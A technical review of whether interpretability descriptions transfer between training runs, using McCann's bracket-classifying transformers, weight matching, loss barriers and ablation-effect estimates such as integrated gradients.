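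McCann trained two cohorts of five runs. The runs in the first cohort (seeds 0 to 4) share frozen embedding and output matrices, which came from seed 0 and hold 5,824 weights, less than 6 per cent of the total. The runs in the second cohort (seeds 100 to 104) share no trained weights. Seed 0 is the reference.

McCann describes its algorithm in roughly these steps:

1. The embedding marks each token as an opening or closing bracket and records its kind.
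2. In the first layer, the depth head averages 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket over all tokens so far.
3. Another first-layer head, the family head, looks up the nearest earlier opening bracket of the same kind as the current token.
4. The first MLP multiplies the depth head's average by the number of tokens so far and rounds the result to one of nine depths. It also flags a closing bracket if its kind differs from the kind that the family head found.
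5. In the second layer, one head averages these flags over all tokens so far.
6. The second MLP reports an invalid sequence if the average is above zero, and it also cleans up the depth signal.

In the sequence "([]}", the depth head's average after three tokens is 1/3, which the MLP converts to a depth of 1. The final "}" has no earlier "{", so the MLP flags it. The second-layer head averages one flag over four tokens and gets 0.25, so the network classifies the sequence as invalid. Later tokens would dilute this average but could not reduce it to zero.

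Some of these roles have good support. The depth head's query-key product is small, with a norm of 0.37, so it attends to all earlier tokens almost equally. Its value-output product is large, with a norm of 30.16, so it writes a strong signal to the stream. Ablating this head raises the loss by 23, more than ablating any other head. The trained network also seems to handle this step the same way as the bracket program that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand.

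### Four tests with fixed thresholds

McCann set four thresholds before the analysis, so that a failed claim could not quietly turn into a weaker one.

| Test | What it measures | Threshold | First run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | KL divergence of the network's outputs from the target outputs | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights | Mean squared difference from the reference in the worst-matching weight matrix, after a search over symmetries | below 0.001 | 0 |
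| Patch effects | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's output with its mean | above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Ablation effects | Correlation between predicted and measured increases in loss when a component is ablated | above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. McCann defines the behaviour test as the KL divergence between the reference's outputs and the network's. This would be exactly zero for the first run measured against itself. The reported score instead compares the network's outputs with the correct answers. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of p, the divergence is −ln p, so the threshold of 0.0001 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999.

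The first run narrowly missed this threshold, with an average score of 0.000174 over its three outputs. The token output scored 0.0000375, validity 0.000122 and depth 0.000363. In the post, McCann attributes the miss to the depth output alone. Validity was also slightly over the threshold, but the average of the token and validity scores would have passed.

The depth output is difficult because the first MLP has to turn a continuous signal into nine separate depths. At the fiftieth token, one extra bracket changes the depth head's average by only 1/50. ReLU neurons produce ramps rather than sharp steps, so near a boundary the network splits its probability between two neighbouring depths. The other four runs in the cohort also missed the threshold, with scores from 0.000181 to 0.00044. McCann reported the miss and did not change the threshold.

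To check that the tests could detect a wrong model, McCann built a decoy from the first run. In the matrix that produces the depth output, McCann replaced the weights for depths 0 and 1 with their average, then did the same for depths 2 and 3, and so on. The decoy therefore cannot tell the two depths in a pair apart. On 100,000 samples, its behaviour score was 0.226, compared with 0.000232 for the real network, and its weight score was 0.357 instead of 0.

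This decoy was easy to catch because any measure of accuracy would have exposed it. Choosing between two equally likely depths adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its score on the depth output. Averaged over three outputs, that is 0.23, the decoy's whole score. A harder decoy would give the right answers by a different method, or keep the network intact and attach the wrong labels.

The first run could not fail the other three tests, because its own weights serve as the reference. The predicted patch and ablation effects also come from the same network as the measured ones, through a method (integrated gradients) that reproduces the measured effects almost by definition. McCann acknowledges this and treats the three results as checks that the code works. Only the other runs could fail these tests, and they did fail them.

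The behaviour test compares the network with the correct answers, so it measures how well the network learned the task. A network that nobody had tried to interpret could get the same score. McCann nevertheless considers it a substantive test of the reference.

### What the labels add

If the reference is the first run's weights, none of the four tests uses the labels. Swapping the labels of the depth head and the family head would leave every score the same. Comparing the reference with another run has the same limitation, because a close match would show that the two networks are alike without showing that anyone understands either of them.

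The labels are still the only part a person can read, and they describe what to look for in another run, such as a first-layer head that attends evenly and writes a strong signal. It is therefore important to test them separately, and there are reasons to doubt some of them.

As written, the six steps do not solve the task. When the network reaches the ")" in "([)]", the family head finds an earlier "(", so the MLP raises no flag, even though the "[" is still open. Once each kind of bracket has opened at least once, the steps can never flag another error. In at least one in eight random sequences, the first bracket of each kind is an opening one, so the steps would flag nothing, although nearly every long random sequence is invalid. The trained network's validity score is too low for it to be making that many mistakes.

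The labels therefore leave out something the network does. First-layer heads receive only tokens and positions, so they generally cannot identify which brackets are still open. It seems more likely that part of the matching happens in the second layer, as in most of Sharma and colleagues' networks. The label that describes a second-layer head as averaging flags is also doubtful. The head's query-key norm is 16.65, which by McCann's own rule of thumb suggests selective attention rather than an even average. A head that attended mainly to flagged tokens would do the same job.

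Labels that come from regression need care because the network may not use a signal that regression can recover. Sharma and colleagues could recover nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the directions that carried it had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant bracket pairs by about 97 percentage points. The network may still have made some use of the depth signal, since removing regression-derived directions from the queries and keys did disrupt attention. McCann's depth label is better supported because depth is one of the network's outputs and ablating the depth head greatly harms performance. A label for an intermediate signal, such as the family match, would need its own intervention.

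### Requiring a description to hold at every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a way to test a description itself. They borrow from program analysis, where researchers check that a simplified account of a program is accurate. The researcher divides the network into steps, often its layers or blocks, and the description into the same number of steps. The description uses discrete symbols, such as "depth 2, no error so far", while the network uses activations. One function translates activations into symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations.

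The description then has to satisfy four axioms, each on all but a small share ε of inputs:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Start from the network's actual state before a step. The description's version of that step gives the same symbols as the network's. |
| Prefix equivalence | Start from the input. After any number of steps, the description's symbols equal the translation of the network's activations. |
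| Component replaceability | Replace one step of the network with the description's version. The network's final answer stays the same. |
| Prefix replaceability | Replace all steps up to some point with the description's versions. The network's final answer stays the same. |

If f is a step of the network, g is the matching step of the description, s is the network's state before the step, and a and a′ translate activations into symbols before and after it, component equivalence requires

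a′(f(s)) = g(a(s))

The prefix axioms do not follow from the single-step axioms, because errors can build up. If each of ten steps gives the wrong symbols on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 50 per cent. With twenty steps, the single-step results would guarantee nothing about the whole chain. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition gave evidence similar to what the two single-step axioms require, but none for the two prefix axioms.

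Applying these axioms to McCann's labels would expose the problem with "([)]". After the first layer, the description's symbols would include "no error so far". The researcher would translate the symbols into activations, feed these to the second layer and compare the final output with the original network's. The original network almost certainly reports an error, but the modified network would probably output "valid" because its second layer would receive no sign of an error. The sequence would then count against the description.

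Checking the axioms takes little compute. The researcher runs the comparison on many test inputs and counts the failures. No failures in 1,000 inputs would put the error rate below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Palumbo and colleagues did this for the modular addition network and for a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They found that the transformer's first block splits the formula into clauses and the second evaluates it under different assignments of true and false to the variables. They could describe the first block using attention patterns alone, but had to fit decision trees to describe the second.

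A copy of the network, with translations that change nothing, would satisfy all four equations perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such a copy by requiring discrete symbols and a language that people can interpret, but they leave the researcher to judge what counts as interpretable. A description can also satisfy the axioms while containing superfluous parts. For example, it can pass if it tracks depth correctly but the network never uses depth, because writing an unused signal into the activations does not affect the output. Palumbo and colleagues call the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

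This approach suits transfer between runs because the description can stay fixed while the researcher fits new translations for each run. The description specifies what the runs are supposed to share, and the translations account for differences such as a rotated residual stream. The translations have to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the depth from the raw tokens even if the network never did.

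### Extracting a program from a trained network

Researchers can also derive a program from trained weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first translate a small GPT-2-style network into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if every LayerNorm can be replaced by a fixed linear operation, which was approximately true of most networks they could decompile. The resulting program has a variable for every path through the network, so it can be enormous. They then delete the parts that barely affect the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select the previous token".

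For a one-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation was a program of 56 lines. For a four-layer network that does the same task, it was 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both programs to three lines, which average over the tokens so far to find how common each character is and give the most common one the highest score.

Huang and colleagues also extracted a short program from a network trained on one kind of bracket nested up to four deep. The program computes the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far and allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are open. This closely resembles the depth step McCann described, but the program came from the network's weights and then had to reproduce the network's predictions. For two other depth limits, the extracted programs gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights, which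 a human author would have had no reason to do.

A short program matches the network less closely. Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Where networks trained on short inputs also worked on longer ones, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. They failed on every task where the networks could not handle longer inputs.

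McCann's network may belong with the failures. When McCann trained only on sequences of at most 48 tokens, accuracy on depth fell to roughly 95 per cent for sequences of 50 to 60 tokens, because the first MLP's depth boundaries were tied to the positions in the training data. A short program that counts brackets would not make these errors, so it could not fully describe this network.

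## Aligning another run's weights to the reference

Once a researcher has a reference, they put a second run into the same coordinates. Weight matching does this using only the two sets of weights, without any data. It searches for the combination of reorderings, rotations and other function-preserving changes that brings the second run's weights closest to the reference's. The result is a list of counterparts between the two runs and a measure of how much their weights still differ.

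Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced the method for reordering neurons, and Theus and colleagues extended it to the heads and residual stream of transformers. Let A be the reference's weights, B the second run's weights, and π a combination of allowed changes. The aim is to make this squared distance as small as possible:

‖A − π(B)‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖π(B)‖² − 2⟨A, π(B)⟩

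Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights of A, and the inner product ⟨A, π(B)⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two sets of weights. Reordering and rotating do not change ‖B‖, so the distance is smallest when the inner product is largest. Rescaling ReLU neurons changes ‖B‖, so a search that includes rescaling has to minimize the distance itself.

### Pairing neurons and heads

Suppose for now that the two residual streams are already aligned. For every neuron in a layer of the reference and every neuron in the same layer of the new run, the algorithm computes a score, which is the inner product of their incoming weights plus the inner product of their outgoing weights. It then has to give each neuron exactly one partner so that the total score is as high as possible. Taking the best pair first does not always achieve this, as a layer with two neurons shows:

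| | New run, neuron 1 | New run, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, neuron 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Reference, neuron 2 | 8 | 1 |

Choosing the pair with the highest score, 10, leaves a pair with a score of 1, for a total of 11. The other pairing gives 9 + 8 = 17. Finding the pairing with the highest total is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly without trying every possible pairing.

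For heads, Theus and colleagues compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on the coordinates inside a head. They score each possible pair of heads by adding the squared distance between their query-key products to the squared distance between their value-output products. A layer with eight heads gives 64 scores, and the same kind of algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total. The researcher can then align the coordinates inside each pair of heads separately.

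### Fitting the rotation of the residual stream

Every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream consists of vectors in that stream, such as a token's embedding or a neuron's outgoing weights. Let the rows of X be these vectors from the new run, and let the rows of Y be their counterparts from the reference, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes ‖Y − XQ‖².

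Again, this amounts to maximising an inner product, here between XQ and Y. If M = XᵀY, the inner product equals tr(QᵀM), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Then

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is also orthogonal and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives Q = UVᵀ. One decomposition gives the exact answer without gradient descent.

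For an example small enough to do by hand, take a residual stream of two numbers. Two heads in the new run write along (2, 0) and (0, 1), and their counterparts in the reference write along (1, 2) and (0, 1). M then has the rows (2, 4) and (0, 1). A rotation by an angle θ has the rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ), and its inner product with M is

2 cos θ + 4 sin θ + cos θ = 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ

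This reaches its maximum of 5 when cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8, a rotation of about 53 degrees. The best reflection gives only 4.1, so the rotation is the answer.

After the rotation, the new run's heads write along (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the total squared distance from the reference has fallen from 5 to 1. Only the longer vector moved closer to the reference, with its squared distance falling from 5 to 0.2. The shorter vector matched perfectly before the rotation, and its squared distance is now 0.8. Long vectors count for more in a Procrustes fit, so a head with large weights has more influence on the rotation even if the network doesn't use it.

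### Repeating the steps until nothing changes

Each of these steps needs the results of the others. The neuron scores depend on the rotation, and the rotation can only use neurons that already have partners. The algorithm can start from the token embeddings, because the embedding of "cat" in one run corresponds to that of "cat" in the other. It then alternates between fitting the rotation and updating the pairings until nothing changes. In Theus and colleagues' tests on vision transformers, which process images as sequences of small patches, about five rounds were enough.

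Each step solves its own problem exactly, but the alternation stops when no single step brings an improvement, so it can miss improvements that require changing several layers at once. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best reordering of a whole network is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one (assuming P ≠ NP). Their version starts from the existing order and updates one layer at a time, visiting the layers in random order. It recovered the exact order in three or four passes when they matched a network with a scrambled copy of itself, which is an easy case because every neuron has an exact counterpart.

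### Git Re-Basin and the single-basin conjecture

Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to merge networks by averaging their weights, not to compare circuits. Averaging usually fails if the networks are not aligned. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons reverses the signs in both lists without changing the function, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

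The usual measure of this failure is the loss barrier. It moves along the straight line from one set of weights to the other and records how far the loss rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

barrier = the largest value, for t from 0 to 1, of L(tA + (1 − t)π(B)) − [tL(A) + (1 − t)L(B)]

A barrier of zero means that every mixture of the two networks works about as well as the originals. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the neurons of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be reordered so that no barrier remains between the networks. If so, these networks all lie in a single basin, or region of low loss, once their neurons are suitably reordered.

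*Git Re-Basin* provided evidence for this in image classifiers. Weight matching removed the barrier between two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. For ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet, weight matching took 33 seconds and reduced the barrier by 67 per cent. The merged network classified 51.01 per cent of images correctly, compared with 1.38 per cent for an earlier method that went through the layers once and paired neurons only by their incoming weights.

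As Ainsworth and colleagues point out, failing to find a good reordering does not show that none exists, and a network of realistic width has so many possible orders that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove.

However, they constructed two tiny networks that no reordering of neurons can connect. The task is to classify whether a point (x₁, x₂) in a square has x₁ below 0 and x₂ above 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, and both compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), which is negative unless both conditions hold. Network A tests x₂ with a ReLU in its first layer and passes x₁ unchanged to its second layer, which tests x₁. Network B does the tests in the opposite order.

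There are only four ways to reorder B's neurons, so one can check the halfway mixtures by hand. In two of them, the averaged first-layer weights cancel and the network always outputs "no". In the other two, it outputs "yes" whenever x₂ is greater than x₁. All four mixtures are wrong on a quarter of the square, although A and B are correct everywhere on it.

Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the example does not contradict a conjecture about networks trained by SGD. They conclude that connectivity must come from the training procedure and not from the architecture alone. For circuits, the example shows that weight matching, which pairs components within a layer, cannot match a component in layer 1 with one that does the same job in layer 2. Ordinary training can also put the same job in different layers, as it did in the one bracket network of Sharma and colleagues that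 found the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second.

### Barriers between transformers

Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a collection of books. Each had six layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Averaging their weights directly gave a barrier of 4.35, and weight matching reduced it to 1.57.

They then started from the weight-matching alignment and applied learned matching, which adjusts the alignment to lower the barrier directly. Each step mixes the reference with the aligned second network in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the mixture's loss on a batch of text, and uses the gradient to update the reorderings and the rotation. The weights of the two original networks stay fixed apart from these function-preserving changes. This lowered the barrier to 0.41, so the worst mixture's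 perplexity was about 1.5 times that of the originals. When they allowed only reorderings of the residual stream's coordinates instead of rotations, learned matching lowered the barrier no further than 1.58.

The same procedure completely removed the barrier for vision transformers on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These experiments used four seeds, while the language result comes from a single pair of models.

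The newest results, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026), cover much larger models, using released checkpoints that include Pythia models. Li and Shen also use a dual version of learned matching, which transforms both networks toward each other instead of keeping one fixed. The table shows the barriers from both studies.

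| Networks | Study | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 6 layers | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | – |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Theus and colleagues | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 | – |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | Li and Shen | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
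| Pythia, 160 million | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | Li and Shen | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

The barrier also stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and optimisation matter as well as size. They describe their checkpoints as independently trained with identical architectures, so some pairs may differ in more than the seed. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) says that vision models seem easier to align than language models, which fits the results for the small models in the table but not the larger ones.

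Weight matching alone barely lowered the barrier for the Pythia models, and at 410 million and 1 billion parameters it slightly raised it. The pairings it finds may still be useful, though. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching left the pairings of heads and neurons essentially unchanged and only refined the rotation, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees. When they started from weight matching, the barrier between their vision transformers disappeared within two epochs, but without it a barrier remained after 15. Li and Shen likewise found that no pairings changed when they were allowed to. A researcher transferring a circuit would therefore use the same list of counterparts before and after learned matching, and the large drop in the barrier comes from the refined rotation.

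### How closely the bracket networks match

McCann applied weight matching to the bracket networks and scored each result by the mean squared difference of the worst-matched matrix, which had to be below 0.001, instead of measuring a barrier. The four runs that share frozen embedding and output matrices with the reference should be the easiest to align. For each run, McCann tried 16 random head orders, with and without a rotation of the residual stream, and ran six rounds of alternation from each of the 32 starts. The best scores were between 0.49 and 0.58. Refining the rotation by gradient descent lowered them to between 0.26 and 0.30, still more than 260 times the threshold.

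The two weight matrices of the second-layer MLP matched worst, but other weights were mismatched too. The mean squared difference over the whole network was between 0.18 and 0.20.

These numbers are hard to judge because they depend on the size of the weights. McCann describes the threshold as about one part in 100 of a typical weight. If that refers to the root of the squared error, typical weights are about 3, and a score of 0.28 means weights in the worst matrix are off by about a sixth of their size. If it refers to the squared error itself, typical squared weights are about 0.1, and guessing zero for every weight in that matrix would do better than the alignment. Dividing the error by the mean squared weight of each matrix would remove the ambiguity.

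For runs that share no trained weights, the scores were between 6.8 and 8.6. Some of the increase, which comes from the output matrices, may be harmless. The token output has 40 columns, one per token in the vocabulary, but the task uses only nine of the tokens. The network only has to keep the output scores of the other 31 low, and many different columns would do that. Adding the same vector to every column of an output matrix also changes all its output scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but McCann did not search over this change.

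McCann attributes a substantial part of the weight error to unused heads, such as the two in the reference's second layer. However, these heads cannot directly cause the runs with shared matrices to fail the test. The score depends only on the worst matrix, which belongs to the MLP, so deleting the unused heads would not change it. They could still affect the score indirectly, because their large weights influence the rotation. Leaving them out of the fit would be an easy way to check.

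### Whether a better search could pass the threshold

McCann argues that the remaining error reflects a real difference between the runs rather than a weak search, but the two supporting observations do not settle whether it does. The first is that the algorithm aligned the reference with itself to an error of about 10⁻¹⁰. This is the easy case, because every neuron has an exact match. The second is that all 32 starting configurations ended with similar scores for the other runs. Those searches cannot have reached the best alignment, since refining the rotation afterwards cut the error roughly in half.

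The main argument is an experiment that tried to align weights and activations together. McCann searched for a rotation R that minimises

(1 − λ) × weight error + λ × activation error

with λ set to 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. No setting came near the threshold for any pair of runs. Every setting above 0 also gave a rotation that was worse on both errors than the one found at λ = 0. McCann concludes that the best rotation for the weights and the best rotation for the activations lie in disconnected basins. *Features of SAEs are universal* presents this as an answer to the objection that more search would fix the problem.

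The following analysis of the loss, as McCann prints it, is this report's own. It suggests that the search failed.

At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 times the weight error plus 0.1 times the activation error. Suppose the rotation found at λ = 0 has a weight error of 0.28 and an activation error of 1.0, and the search at λ = 0.1 returns a rotation with errors of 0.30 and 1.1. The returned rotation has a loss of 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.38, but the earlier rotation would have a loss of 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.352. A rotation that is worse on both errors has a higher loss whenever both coefficients are positive, so it cannot be the minimum. A rotation with two worse reported errors could be the minimum only if the loss used the average weight error over matrices while the reported weight error was that of the worst matrix, because the average could then fall while the reported error rose.

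At λ = 1, the weight error drops out of the loss, leaving a Procrustes problem on the activations that a single matrix decomposition solves exactly. No rotation can have a lower activation error than this solution, including the λ = 0 rotation, which is fitted without the activations. If the search at λ = 1 gave a higher activation error than the λ = 0 rotation, the optimiser failed to find the minimum.

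At λ = 10 and λ = 100, the weight error has a coefficient of −9 or −99, so a larger weight error lowers the loss. A poor match between the weights is therefore expected, and the results at these two settings are not evidence for or against a trade-off. The printed formula may differ from the one McCann ran. If the code added λ times the activation error to the full weight error, both coefficients would be positive at every setting, and the argument about λ = 0.1 would apply to all of them. McCann has released the code, so it should be possible to check which version produced the results.

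The experiment could have found the best rotation exactly, without gradient descent. With the order of heads and neurons and the coordinates inside each head held fixed, the rotation of the residual stream multiplies each weight matrix on only one side. Minimizing the total squared weight error is therefore a Procrustes problem, as is minimizing the activation error. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two is also a Procrustes problem, whose matrix M is the weighted sum of the separate ones. One decomposition of M would give the exact best rotation for each λ from 0 to 1. As λ rises, the weight error of these exact solutions never falls and their activation error never rises. The researcher could then update the pairings and repeat.

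The form of the rotation is a smaller concern. McCann builds R with a Cayley transform, which turns an antisymmetric matrix S into the orthogonal matrix (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹. This keeps R orthogonal throughout the search, but it produces only rotations, so the result can't include a reflection, such as flipping the sign of one coordinate, unless the starting alignment already contains one. Li and Shen note that the Cayley transform also cannot represent any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, though it can come arbitrarily close to those that are rotations. Excluding reflections probably does little harm, because in a Procrustes fit whose best answer is a reflection, using the best rotation instead adds only four times the smallest singular value of M to the squared error. In Li and Shen's comparison, the Cayley form led to lower barriers than the matrix exponential, which covers every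 rotation.

Their dual matching, which transforms both networks, lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18. Any pair of changes to both networks is equivalent to a single change to one of them, so transforming both adds no new alignments, and the improvement shows how much the search procedure matters.

This does not make it likely that a better search would pass McCann's threshold. The frozen embedding and output matrices probably fix every direction of the residual stream, so almost any rotation that improves the match inside the network worsens the match between the shared embedding and output vectors. Runs that divide the same work differently among their neurons would also fail, however good the search. Still, the experiment shows only that one optimiser did not find a passing alignment, not that none exists.

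### Why networks with different weights can have a low barrier

Mixtures of two aligned transformers work almost as well as the originals, even though the weights of much smaller networks cannot be matched to within 0.5. These results are compatible because a barrier of zero requires the loss to stay low between the two sets of weights, while McCann's test requires the two sets to be nearly the same.

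In the earlier example, two runs mark the previous token, one with a single head at strength 4 beside an idle head, the other with two heads at strength 2. If all these heads differ only in their output matrices, averaging the weights gives heads that write at strengths 3 and 1, which still add up to 4. Every mixture of the two runs computes the same function, so the barrier is zero. Yet the squared difference in strength is 4 for each head, and no reordering or rotation reduces it.

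Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Combinability*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. After weight matching, many weights differed clearly between the two networks, and the networks gave different answers on a substantial fraction of test images. Still, choosing each weight at random from one network or the other produced networks whose accuracy was at most 4.2 percentage points below the average of the originals. Always choosing the weight closer to zero, however, produced a network with low accuracy.

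Csiszárik and colleagues also found that two networks aligned with a common third network could be mixed with each other. For transfer, aligning every run with one reference may therefore be enough to align the runs with one another. McCann did not report barriers for the bracket networks, so we don't know whether they would also still work after averaging. They are narrow, and narrow networks were the hardest to connect in *Git Re-Basin*.

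A low barrier is also weak evidence that the list of counterparts is right. Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately spoiled their alignments by giving random new partners to the filters in one layer whose activity matched least well. In four layers, they could re-pair every filter this way and the averaged network still worked well. In the others, accuracy fell only mildly until about half the pairs were wrong. If a circuit description depends on a particular head or neuron, a researcher could match it to the wrong counterpart and still get a low barrier.

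## Predicting the effect of removing a component

To test the counterparts that weight matching finds, a researcher ablates the components of the reference and their counterparts in the new run one at a time, using the same prompts, and compares the two lists of effects.

The usual comparison is the Pearson correlation r. If xᵢ is the effect of component i in the reference, yᵢ is the effect of its counterpart, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages,

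r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

An r of 1 means that the effects lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, so r would be 1 even if every counterpart had exactly half the predicted effect. A study should therefore report the size of the errors too.

### Estimating an effect from gradients

Ablating components one by one takes a separate pass through the network for each, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Let a be a component's output on some input, m its mean output over the dataset, and L(a) the loss when the rest of the network runs as usual. The true effect of mean ablation on this input is L(m) − L(a). Attribution patching estimates it from the slope of the loss at the starting point:

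L(m) − L(a) ≈ ∇L(a) · (m − a)

One backward pass gives this slope for every component, so the method takes very little compute. But it approximates the loss as linear between a and m, which may be far apart.

Integrated gradients follows the slope along the whole path:

L(m) − L(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(a + t(m − a)) · (m − a) dt

For example, suppose the output a is a single number and the loss is 0.5 + (a − 2)²/10. On one input the output is 2, and its mean is 5. Ablation raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.4, an effect of 0.9. The slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. The slope rises linearly to 0.6 at 5, so its average along the path is 0.3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives the exact effect, 0.9.

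This agreement, called completeness, holds for any differentiable loss because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, the only error comes from approximating the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps.

Integrated gradients and ablation are therefore two ways of computing the same number. McCann compared them within each of five bracket networks, using 32 steps, and found correlations between 0.9995 and 0.9999. An untrained network would produce correlations about as high, so they are not evidence that a description is right.

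Integrated gradients needs 32 gradient calculations for each component to estimate what one ablation measures directly, so it doesn't save any work. For a transfer, the researcher can ablate the reference's components and use the measured effects as predictions.

### Why attribution patching fails on a trained network's loss

McCann also compared the two estimates on a trained Pythia-70m model, replacing each of its six blocks in turn and measuring the loss on eight sequences of 128 tokens. The loss before ablation was 3.13.

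| Block | Measured rise in loss | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.04 | 0.15 | 5.87 |
| 1 | 6.02 | 0.03 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 0.12 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 5.56 | 0.06 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 0.37 | 5.36 |

The correlation with the measured effects was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. Six points are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. The sizes of the predictions are stronger evidence against attribution patching. It never predicted a rise above 0.37, while the smallest actual rise was 5.10.

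In the five bracket networks, attribution patching gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann describes three of the five as anti-correlated, but with ten components a correlation must be about 0.63 away from zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only one of the three meets that threshold. A safer conclusion is that the estimates carried little information.

McCann argues that a straight-line estimate is unreliable because gradients are small and noisy once training has converged. This is roughly right, but the gradient that training brings close to zero is the one with respect to the weights, averaged over the data. The gradient with respect to a component's output on one input can still be large, especially in a language model with a loss of 3.13.

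These gradients cancel when averaged over inputs, because mean-ablating a component has exactly the same effect as changing the weights so that the component's output weights are zero and its mean output is added to the layer's bias. Averaged over the data, the attribution patching estimate is the slope of the loss at the start of that change. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so the estimate should be about zero for every component, however important. Any remainder is noise from the small sample and incomplete training. The argument applies fully to Pythia, whose layers have biases, but only partly to the bracket networks, which have none.

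It also applies only to the loss that training minimised. Many circuit studies measure something else, such as the difference between the scores of two answers, and attribution patching can work well for those measures. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested it on a model of the fruit fly's visual system by measuring how connections affect the direction of motion the model outputs. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the real effects when the formula used the same replacement value as the experiment, but only 0.126 when the formula assumed replacement by zero and the experiment inserted a mean. McCann's advice to use integrated gradients by default on any converged model therefore seems too broad.

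### Correlations between bracket networks

The informative test uses the effects of removing components in one run to predict the effects in another. McCann aligned four bracket networks with the reference network and compared the effects of removing ten components in each pair. All four networks share the reference's frozen embedding and output matrices. The ten components are presumably the eight heads and two MLP layers.

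| New run | Divergence from the reference's outputs | Correlation of component effects |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.000053 | 0.694 |
| Seed 2 | 0.000190 | 0.541 |
| Seed 3 | 0.000026 | 0.631 |
| Seed 4 | 0.000024 | 0.524 |

The outputs nearly match, and three of the four runs pass the behaviour threshold of 0.0001. None comes close to the 0.99 threshold for component effects. McCann had planned separate tests for patching and ablation, but between runs both reduce to this one measurement.

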